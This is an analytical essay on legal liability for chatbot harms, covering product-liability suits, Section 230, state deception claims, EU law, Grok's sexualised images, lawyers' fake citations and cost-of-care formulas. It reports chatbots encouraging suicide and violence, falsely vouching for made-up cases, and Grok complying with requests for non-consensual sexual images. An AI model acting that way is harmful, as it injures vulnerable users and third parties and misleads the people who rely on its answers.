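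A developer can know that some of its users are in danger more easily than it can know which ones. OpenAI relies on that difference in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker in a design case like the Raines', because manufacturers have to design for the kinds of people who will use a product, even if they don't know who the individual users are. It is weaker still if the user told the chatbot what he was thinking.

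### Did it cause the harm, and who shares the fault?

Causation may be the hardest part of the Raines' case. In California, a defect must have been a *substantial factor* in the harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the causal link to anything a defendant had done earlier. They made exceptions, for example where the defendant's wrong had caused the state of mind that led to the death.

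OpenAI's argument that the boy had been at risk for years is a serious answer on this point, because nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But his vulnerability doesn't settle the matter. A product can be most dangerous to people who were already in trouble, and the law generally doesn't excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable. The Raines need evidence of what the conversations changed. The full record, which OpenAI says supports its case, will probably matter more than anything else either side produces.

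Other plaintiffs face the same problem. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the suit over Zane Shamblin, 23, whose parents blame both his mental illness and his death on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If many users got worse after the same upgrade, that would be some evidence that it was a cause. A handful of lawsuits cannot show such a pattern, because people who were unharmed do not sue, but OpenAI could look for it in its own records.

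Under *comparative fault*, if the company is partly to blame, the jury divides the responsibility by percentage. California applies this rule even to strict liability, so the injured person's carelessness reduces the award but does not cancel it. Courts judge a teenager against a reasonable person of the same age and experience, which leaves less room to blame a 16-year-old than an adult.

Suppose a jury finds the man who halved his epilepsy tablets and hit a cyclist 40% at fault, and the company behind the app 60%. If his own losses were $100,000, he would receive $60,000. If the jury had found him 51% at fault, he would receive $49,000 in California but nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred most claims by people who are more than 50% at fault for their own injuries. In Florida, raising his share from 50% to 51% because he failed to check the app's answer could therefore free the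 company from paying him anything.

The cyclist did nothing wrong, so nothing comes off her claim on her own account. Suppose she has lost $300,000 in medical bills and wages, and a jury values her pain at another $200,000. The man has no money. In Florida the company pays only its own share:

0.6 × $500,000 = $300,000

In California it can have to pay all of her financial losses, and its share of the rest:

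$300,000 + 0.6 × $200,000 = $420,000

In both states, then, any blame the company shifts to the user also reduces what a third party recovers. This gives a company good reason to raise users' duties in court even if it does not intend to sue them.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. People who are defamed on a social network can therefore usually sue only the person who wrote the post. If Section 230 covered ChatGPT's answers, a judge could dismiss many of these cases without considering design.

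Section 230 may not protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes its own answers and the statute excludes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's best argument is that the model draws on text other people wrote and responds to what the user types, so it organises other people's information as a search engine does. That is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it composes an encouraging reply of its own.

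Altman himself told senators in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. The contrast may mean little, since a defendant who leaves a possible defence out of its answer risks losing it. Even for content that users post, Section 230 doesn't cover everything. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap because their complaint was about the company's own design. They said a filter that displayed the user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles per hour.

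### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 12 California cases, including the Raines', to be coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, so that one judge would manage the evidence and the common legal arguments. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court order also delayed the Raines' case, because it paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge and temporarily stopped further argument over whether the complaints were legally sound.

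Judge Ethan Schulman, who has since taken over, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, including one by the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families described that day in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

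Murphy decided only that the suits were complex and had enough in common to go before one judge, though some commentary makes the coordination sound like a victory. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that the case "will rewrite" the law of product liability for AI, and it may. The claims vary more than their shared title suggests. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists allegations about delusions and general psychological decline as well as suicide, and a design that was defective for one plaintiff may have been harmless for another.

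In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related federal suit over a user's suicide while a California state court dealt with the same man's killing of his mother, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. This ruling was also procedural and made no finding that OpenAI was at fault.

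### When the defendant runs out of money

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement can give a family money and end years of litigation, but it leaves no verdict on the design, and other parents don't learn from it what the company knew.

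Nine months later Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), a buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the service will keep running.

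A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and a buyer at this kind of auction normally takes the business free of its old debts. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers, landlords and other creditors. If the whole $32 million were left for these creditors and their claims came to $320 million, a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. A family that settled in January and was paid promptly is much better off than one whose case was still pending in October.

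Insurance may cover some of the gap. So may a solvent co-defendant, which is one reason Conway's decision to keep Google in the case mattered. Still, a remedy after the harm can do little if the company has no money left, and the threat of one will hardly deter a start-up that expects to run out of cash anyway. The product carries on under a new owner. OpenAI and Google are far larger, so their victims are less likely to face this problem, but small companies build many of the companion apps that teenagers use.

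### What did the company promise?

State governments have instead used the law of deceptive trade practices, which prohibits a company from saying or leaving out something in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that would affect their choices. The state does not have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, and it matters little whether a chatbot is a product or whether the user was careless. Section 230 gives the company little protection because its advertisements are its own words.

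Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive and unfair practices and creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General contrasts how OpenAI sells ChatGPT with how it performs. OpenAI's advertisements show one family using ChatGPT to help run a 2,000-acre farm and another using it to build a tamale business, and the state says the advertisements do not mention mistakes. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI's marketing also included a LinkedIn message to parents that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default.

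These claims vary in strength. The remark about experts is arguably a boast that reasonable people discount, and courts allow sellers some boasting. A promise of safety by default is more specific and testable. Florida also cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had problems. The study covered several companies' chatbots, and the researchers counted poor sourcing as well as factual errors, so it is weak evidence that nearly half of ChatGPT's answers are false.

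OpenAI can point to the notice under the text box and to its help pages, which admit that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But small print does not cure an advertisement that gives the opposite impression. OpenAI's contract also tells customers that it does not promise accuracy, and the company cannot easily benefit from both that disclaimer and the advertisement. A dispute over which court should hear Florida's case has delayed it so far. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

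On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable", giving its app an age rating of 12 or 13 that made it look suitable for children, and collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

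The states behind the eight suits share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are better understood as one set of allegations in eight courts than as eight separate investigations. Together with Florida's suit, they could produce nine different rulings. The allegations remain unproven, and the states filed them only two months after a large settlement with Meta, which may have encouraged them to sue.

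Deception law can force a company to change its advertising or pay a penalty, which in Florida can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation, but it does not usually compensate a bereaved family. It also leaves a gap, because a company that makes no promises has not deceived anyone. If the states win only on the wording of OpenAI's assurances, the company's cheapest response would be to make fewer assurances and add more disclaimers, without changing the chatbot.

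### New statutes

The European Union has dealt with several of these problems by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The cutoff may be hard to apply to chatbots, because companies update them constantly and a substantial update can count as a new product. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

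The directive expressly includes software, so a European court does not have to repeat the argument in *Garcia*. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. According to the directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, which is close to the American rule.

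Companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a clause like OpenAI's $240 cap on liability to an American subscriber would have no effect on a claim under the directive. An injured user's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation, so a European court could consider whether the man with epilepsy should have rung a pharmacist. But a third party's fault does not reduce the victim's compensation. If the product was defective, the cyclist could recover her full $500,000 from the developer, compared with $420,000 in California and $300,000 in Florida, and the developer would then have to pursue the man for his share. This seems fairer, because she had no part in the conversation and the developer is better able than she is to bear the risk that the man cannot pay.

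One large uncertainty is whether a chatbot's wrong advice can make it a defective product. The preamble says that information is not a product, and courts have yet to settle how that applies to chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical paper. A developer might make the same argument about a chatbot that gives a wrong dose. The comparison is imperfect, because a newspaper prints what a writer gives it, while a chatbot's software produces the advice, so a failure of that software looks much more like a defect.

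California has passed a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability or their share of the fault. The rule covers users as well as developers, so someone whose agent posts a false accusation cannot use the defense that the agent acted on its own.

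Of two bills in the United States Congress, one would expand developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, create a federal right to sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and stop developers from using contracts to avoid liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about how those systems work and where they fail. Neither has become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

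## Deliberate misuse and professional duties

Most of the users discussed so far trusted a product too much. The case for holding users responsible is much stronger when they mean to do harm. A man who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photograph has chosen the woman and found the picture, and he knows she hasn't agreed. He doesn't need to understand the model to know this is wrong, and he is to blame however weak the tool's safeguards are. But punishing him will protect other women only if it deters people like him, which depends on how many of them get caught and how easy the tool makes it to try.

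### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and people can use it on his social network X by addressing it in a reply. In December 2025 xAI let all users generate and edit images this way. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that making a sexual fake had previously meant finding a suitable tool, uploading a picture, generating the image in private and then posting it. On X a single reply was enough, and Grok's own account published the result in the same thread, where the woman pictured and her followers could see it.

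The European research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok generated in the last week of December, and found that simple, direct requests had worked, so users did not have to trick the software. The group's *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

The surge came after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini made by Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men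 and children, over a slightly longer period, and put the total at about three million. This included an estimated 23,000 images of children, which the group extrapolated from 101 in a sample of 20,000 images.

These figures are estimates of images, not of victims. The Center included people in swimwear, and it did not examine the prompts, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with people Grok invented, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. If only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed real women, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual fakes, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

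On 3 January Musk announced that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms already made users responsible for outputs, much as other companies' acceptable use policies do. But the comparison with uploading leaves out the company's part, because someone who uploads a fake already has it, whereas Grok made these images and posted them.

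X limited the public image tool to paying subscribers on 8 January, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images then fell significantly. Subscribers are easier to trace because they have a payment card on file. But X was now charging for the feature that people had abused, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that critics called the change "insulting". The separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). About a week later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into bikinis and similar clothing for all users, including subscribers.

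### After the restrictions

The share of Grok's public images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. X announced the bikini restriction only at the end of that period, so the paywall or some unannounced filter probably caused much of the fall. Musk's threat and the public anger may also have deterred some users, but large numbers of these images kept appearing for days after the threat, and the numbers fell once the product changed.

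To measure what remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of those analysed) a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, which may have been true.

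The figures of half of all images and 3% cannot be compared to measure a fall in abuse, because AI Forensics counted anybody wearing little clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only successful requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the restrictions, so they cannot say how much this abuse declined, but they do show that it continued throughout the five weeks. Many users asked for small changes, such as opening two shirt buttons or making a dress transparent, which a filter looking for nudity could easily miss.

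Their figures also support action against individuals. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20.3% of the cases. Closing those nine accounts early could have prevented many of these cases with almost no effect on anyone else. But 669 users appeared only once, and they made about 44% of the images. Banning these users afterwards would not have helped the people in those images, whereas a filter could have stopped a first request.

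The private version of Grok remained much more permissive. In January nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 about two weeks later, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. When a reporter told Grok that the man in the picture had been abused as a child, it still put him in a more humiliating pose. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly identical requests and refused them all. These were spot checks, but they show that refusing was technically possible. Grok's website was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

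xAI did eventually take a user to court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges, alleging that he had breached its terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as apparently the first case of its kind. xAI says the man engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. If so, he bears much more of the responsibility than the company does for that material, but his case has little in common with the December images, which needed no such effort.

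In November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualized images under their consumer protection laws. Virginia claims that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and points to a "spicy mode" that the company marketed. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary responsible for Grok, answered that it had acted promptly against "bad actors" and that individuals who try to make such images should be prosecuted (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company is right about prosecution, but regulators can still investigate why the product complied with these users' requests.

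Regulators have been slow to answer that question. France began an investigation on 2 January, Britain's media regulator Ofcom on 12 January and the European Commission on 26 January, while Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

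### Punishing the publisher or banning the tool

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. An offender can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An earlier audit of X, cited by Fontana and colleagues, supports the need for a deadline. In three weeks, X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those they reported for breach of copyright.

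The Act fits the Grok case poorly. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. It also punishes the person who publishes an image, and on X the chatbot's account posted the images. A court would have to decide whether the user who typed the request had published them. British law avoids part of this difficulty by making it a crime to create such an image, whether or not anyone shares it.

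There is little sign so far that the American law has deterred people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums that host sexual fakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later after losing a service provider. The researchers used each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much activity to expect without these events. Posts and requests for fakes did not fall below that level and often rose above it. Some of the rise must come from people moving from MrDeepfakes. The data also end in September 2025, before platforms had any duty to remove images, so the study tests the effect of announcing a penalty more than the effect of enforcing it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that forum users knew the law applied to platforms and to people who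 share images, but not to people who request them or teach others how to make them.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored* that current EU rules also rely on victims to find sexual fakes and report them, and set no fixed deadline for removal. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including one in six of the women, to such material. That figure is broad, since they found live manipulated images of only eight members. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an undressing app beside the politician's portrait or biography.

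The EU's new ban applies to the tool, before anyone misuses it. AI "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, became illegal on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act, which exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes, but national criminal law still applies to them.

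A ban of this kind is easiest to apply to an app whose only purpose is undressing people. A general chatbot with an image editor is harder, because a tool that can remove a coat from a photo can also remove a dress, and regulators will have to judge its safeguards. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule while the Commission had yet to enforce the existing one against X. Her objection is reasonable for Grok, but the duties of very large platforms do not apply to small undressing sites, where much of the harm takes place.

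### Threats that only the developer can see

Some people use a chatbot while planning to hurt someone, and the intended victim usually can't know about the conversation. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360 reports that OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and argues that it had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting.

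American law generally does not require people to prevent a stranger's crime, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, and no human professional reads what most of its users write. But its software can scan every message, so whether it "could not have known" depends partly on what it chose to look for. In the Florida case, the answer will also depend on what the gunman typed, since a company would learn very little from a question about how a gun works and much more from a named target and a date.

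A stalking case in San Francisco shows how much a company may have in its records. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. It says a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. She also says OpenAI failed to act on her abuse report. OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day.

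On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also told the company to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs. The order blocked the man's account with the chatbot that had information about his history with her and had allegedly fed his delusions, though it couldn't stop him from using another chatbot.

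Punishing the user was unlikely to work here. Police had arrested him in January and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, but he was found incompetent to stand trial, and the woman says a procedural failure by the state then led to his release. The threat of punishment works best on people who can weigh consequences, which a delusional man may be unable to do. Apart from the state, the company was in the best position to interrupt him.

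A company that detects a threat still has to decide what to do about it. OpenAI banned the account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia in 2025 after its systems detected violent content. It considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

More reports to the police would mean more surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Company staff reviewing the flags would read the private conversations of crime novelists, people frightened by their own violent thoughts, and women asking what to do about a stalker. If the company passed every flag to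 the police, officers would visit some of these people, and others would stop asking for help.

Users lose much less privacy when a company looks closely at only a few accounts, for specific reasons. The woman in San Francisco says she had already told OpenAI who was threatening her, and its software had flagged him. OpenAI could have checked her report against that flag without anyone reading a stranger's chats. A company that collects such reports should have people who can act on them quickly and a way for suspended users to appeal.

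### Lawyers and invented citations

Professional duties are different, because lawyers who file invented citations are usually careless and rarely mean to deceive anyone. Their duty to check is still fair. They are trained to read cases, clients pay them for the work, and their licence depends on their honesty with courts. They can also look up a citation in a legal database in a minute or two, whereas the man with epilepsy had no quick way to check a dose. The duty is also older than chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry.

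The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

Penalties have since grown. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations. He wrote that the cited authorities had nearly persuaded him before he looked them up and found that they did not exist. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an appeal whose opening brief contained 23 quotations, 21 of them made up.

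Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions worldwide that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in court filings. It contained 509 cases in early November 2025, and he said that the rate of new cases had risen from about two a week to two or three a day. At a steady two a day since then, the total would now be about 1,300. Many of these cases involve people who represent themselves. They have no legal training or licence, and often no subscription to a legal database, so a court has good reason to treat them more leniently than it treats lawyers.

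The rising count suggests that sanctions have not solved the problem, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. The count could also be rising because more lawyers use AI and because judges and opposing lawyers now look for fakes. The American Bar Association's survey found that the share of American lawyers who used AI in their work rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. A better measure would be the number of invented citations per thousand filings written with AI, but nobody has that figure. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama wrote that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case before her and referred them to the state bar.

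Heavier penalties may help, but a lawyer who doesn't suspect an error won't be thinking about the fine. Software sellers contribute to this false confidence. In 2024 researchers at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as avoiding or even eliminating invented citations. The tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers. Courts could also have their electronic filing systems compare every citation with a database and reject any brief that cites a nonexistent case. This check would not catch real cases that the brief misdescribes, so lawyers would still have to read the cases they cite.

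### Models that anyone can download

X could restrict Grok within days because Grok runs on the company's computers. The developer of an *open-weight* model gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine. The developer then has no account to suspend and no log that a court could order it to hand over. Users can switch off the filters or retrain the model on new material, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

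People have used this freedom to adapt image models for deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that make an image model depict a particular real person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons were of women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

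Here more of the responsibility has to rest with people further down the chain. The man who trains an add-on on his classmate's photographs is the first person in that chain who could know that she is its target. The websites that host such files come next, and can remove them. Civitai, where most of the add-ons in the study were available, banned depictions of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Shultz and colleagues propose extending duties of care to app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, and want the nudification ban to cover misuse of open-weight models.

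These measures do not reach private users whom nobody can observe, and criminal law may be the only control on them. There are also good reasons to accept some loss of control. Researchers can examine an open-weight model, small firms can build on it cheaply, and a patient can ask it about an illness without sending the question to any company.

The developer remains responsible for what it does before release, when it still has control. It can leave sexual images and pictures of children out of the training data, and test how easily other people could remove its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological weapons out of a language model's training data. The model then resisted further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, though it could still use dangerous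 information supplied in a prompt. Filtering may protect less well against sexual fakes, since a model that has learned to draw bodies and faces separately can often combine them. If a developer cannot prevent such fakes, it can still decide not to publish the weights, a decision that distributors and users cannot make for it.

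## When it is fair to hold users responsible

A lawyer who files invented citations, a man who makes a sexual fake of a colleague and a patient who follows a wrong answer about his tablets have probably all broken a chatbot company's terms of use. Few people would judge them equally harshly. Five questions explain most of the difference:

1. Did the user know about the risk?
2. Could the user control it?
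3. What would taking care have cost?
4. Does the harm fall on the user or on someone else?
5. Did the user intend it?

A user who has read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" knows about a risk only if they also have some idea of which mistakes are likely and when they matter. People vary widely in this. One of the 960 Americans surveyed for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* described AI as "non biased and fact based". Another had asked AI for recipes before, but would not do so when cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, because a mistake could kill. It is fair to ask what a reasonable person in the user's position would have known, so that nobody escapes responsibility by refusing to learn.

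Users control what they ask for and what they do with the answer, but not what the model writes. Their age or state of mind can reduce even that control.

Fairness also depends on who is at risk. People have a good claim to be left alone when they endanger only themselves, but they owe care to anyone else they endanger.

How much each answer matters depends on the others. Porter and colleagues treat knowledge and control as conditions of moral responsibility, so users who lacked either deserve little blame. If they had both, the care they owed depends on how burdensome it would have been and whom they put at risk. If they intended harm, the burden is irrelevant, because they cannot complain that avoiding the harm was too much trouble.

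Blaming the user more does not mean blaming the company less. If two farmhands each leave a gate open and the cattle escape, both are to blame. Shares of blame need to add up to 100% only when a court divides compensation.

### Putting a price on care

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the cost of care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The man employed to look after her had been ashore for 21 hours, and if he had been on board he could have called for help in time. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner was careless if he left out a precaution when:

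B < P × L

Hand decided that the barge's owner had been careless and had to bear part of the loss. The formula therefore began as a way to judge the care of someone who had suffered a harm, although lawyers now use it mostly to judge defendants. Few precautions prevent every accident, so it is useful to compare the burden of a precaution with only the losses it would prevent.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this, even when nobody has been careless, is to make the *least-cost avoider* pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to look for good precautions, and a court does not have to work out what they are.

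An invented example shows how both ideas apply to a chatbot. Suppose it gives 100 million answers about medicines in a month, and one in 100,000 leads to a harm worth $50,000. The 1,000 harms would total $50 million in losses. Users could check every answer against a leaflet or with a pharmacist. At $1 of their time per answer, this would cost $100 million and prevent 60% of the losses, or $30 million. Or the developer could spend $5 million on a filter that withholds risky doses and refers people to a pharmacist, which would prevent 50% of the losses, or $25 million.

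| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50m | $50m |
| Users check every answer | $100m | $20m | $120m |
| The developer runs a filter | $5m | $25m | $30m |
| Both | $105m | $10m | $115m |

(The last row assumes that checking still prevents 60% of whatever harm the filter misses.)

Checking an average answer costs a user $1 and prevents 30 cents of expected loss, so a user who skips the check is not careless under Hand's formula. The developer is careless if it omits the filter, which costs five cents per answer and prevents 25 cents of loss. Users could prevent more harm in total, but the developer is the least-cost avoider because it would spend 20 cents for each dollar of loss prevented, while users would spend $3.33.

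The formula gives the opposite result for a lawyer who can avoid a 5% chance of a $20,000 loss by spending $200 to check a brief. The expected loss is $1,000, five times the cost of the check. On these figures, lawyers' duty to verify citations would be fair even if no court had ever fined anyone for breaching it.

Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. A patient who asks whether to halve the dose of his epilepsy drug faces far more danger than someone who asks whether to take a vitamin with food. If one in 200 questions like the patient's led to $50,000 of harm, the expected loss would be $250 per question, so calling a pharmacist would be well worth $10 of his time. Most people who take these drugs know that missing doses can bring on a seizure, so he probably should have called, but his failure to do so doesn't excuse a developer that left out the filter.

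A developer can also make it reasonable to expect more of users. Suppose its software could flag the riskiest million answers at no extra cost, and these accounted for $15 million of the $25 million in losses that remained after filtering. Checking only the flagged answers would cost users $1 million and prevent $9 million of loss, bringing the total cost down to $22 million, lower than any total in the table. A user who had no good reason to check every answer would still be careless to ignore a flag, because a $1 check would prevent $9 of expected loss.

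### What the formula ignores

The formula adds up costs regardless of who pays them. If users bear all the losses in the example, the developer saves $5 million by not buying the filter, and its customers lose $25 million. The developer doesn't pay for their time, so "check everything" looks like a free safety measure even though it is the most expensive option in the table.

With the filter in place, $25 million of harm remains even though nobody has been careless. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the injured people would bear that loss. Under Calabresi's approach, the developer would pay and could recover the money by charging an extra 25 cents per answer. This spreads the loss over everyone who benefits from the product, and the developer profits if it finds a cheaper way to prevent the remaining harm.

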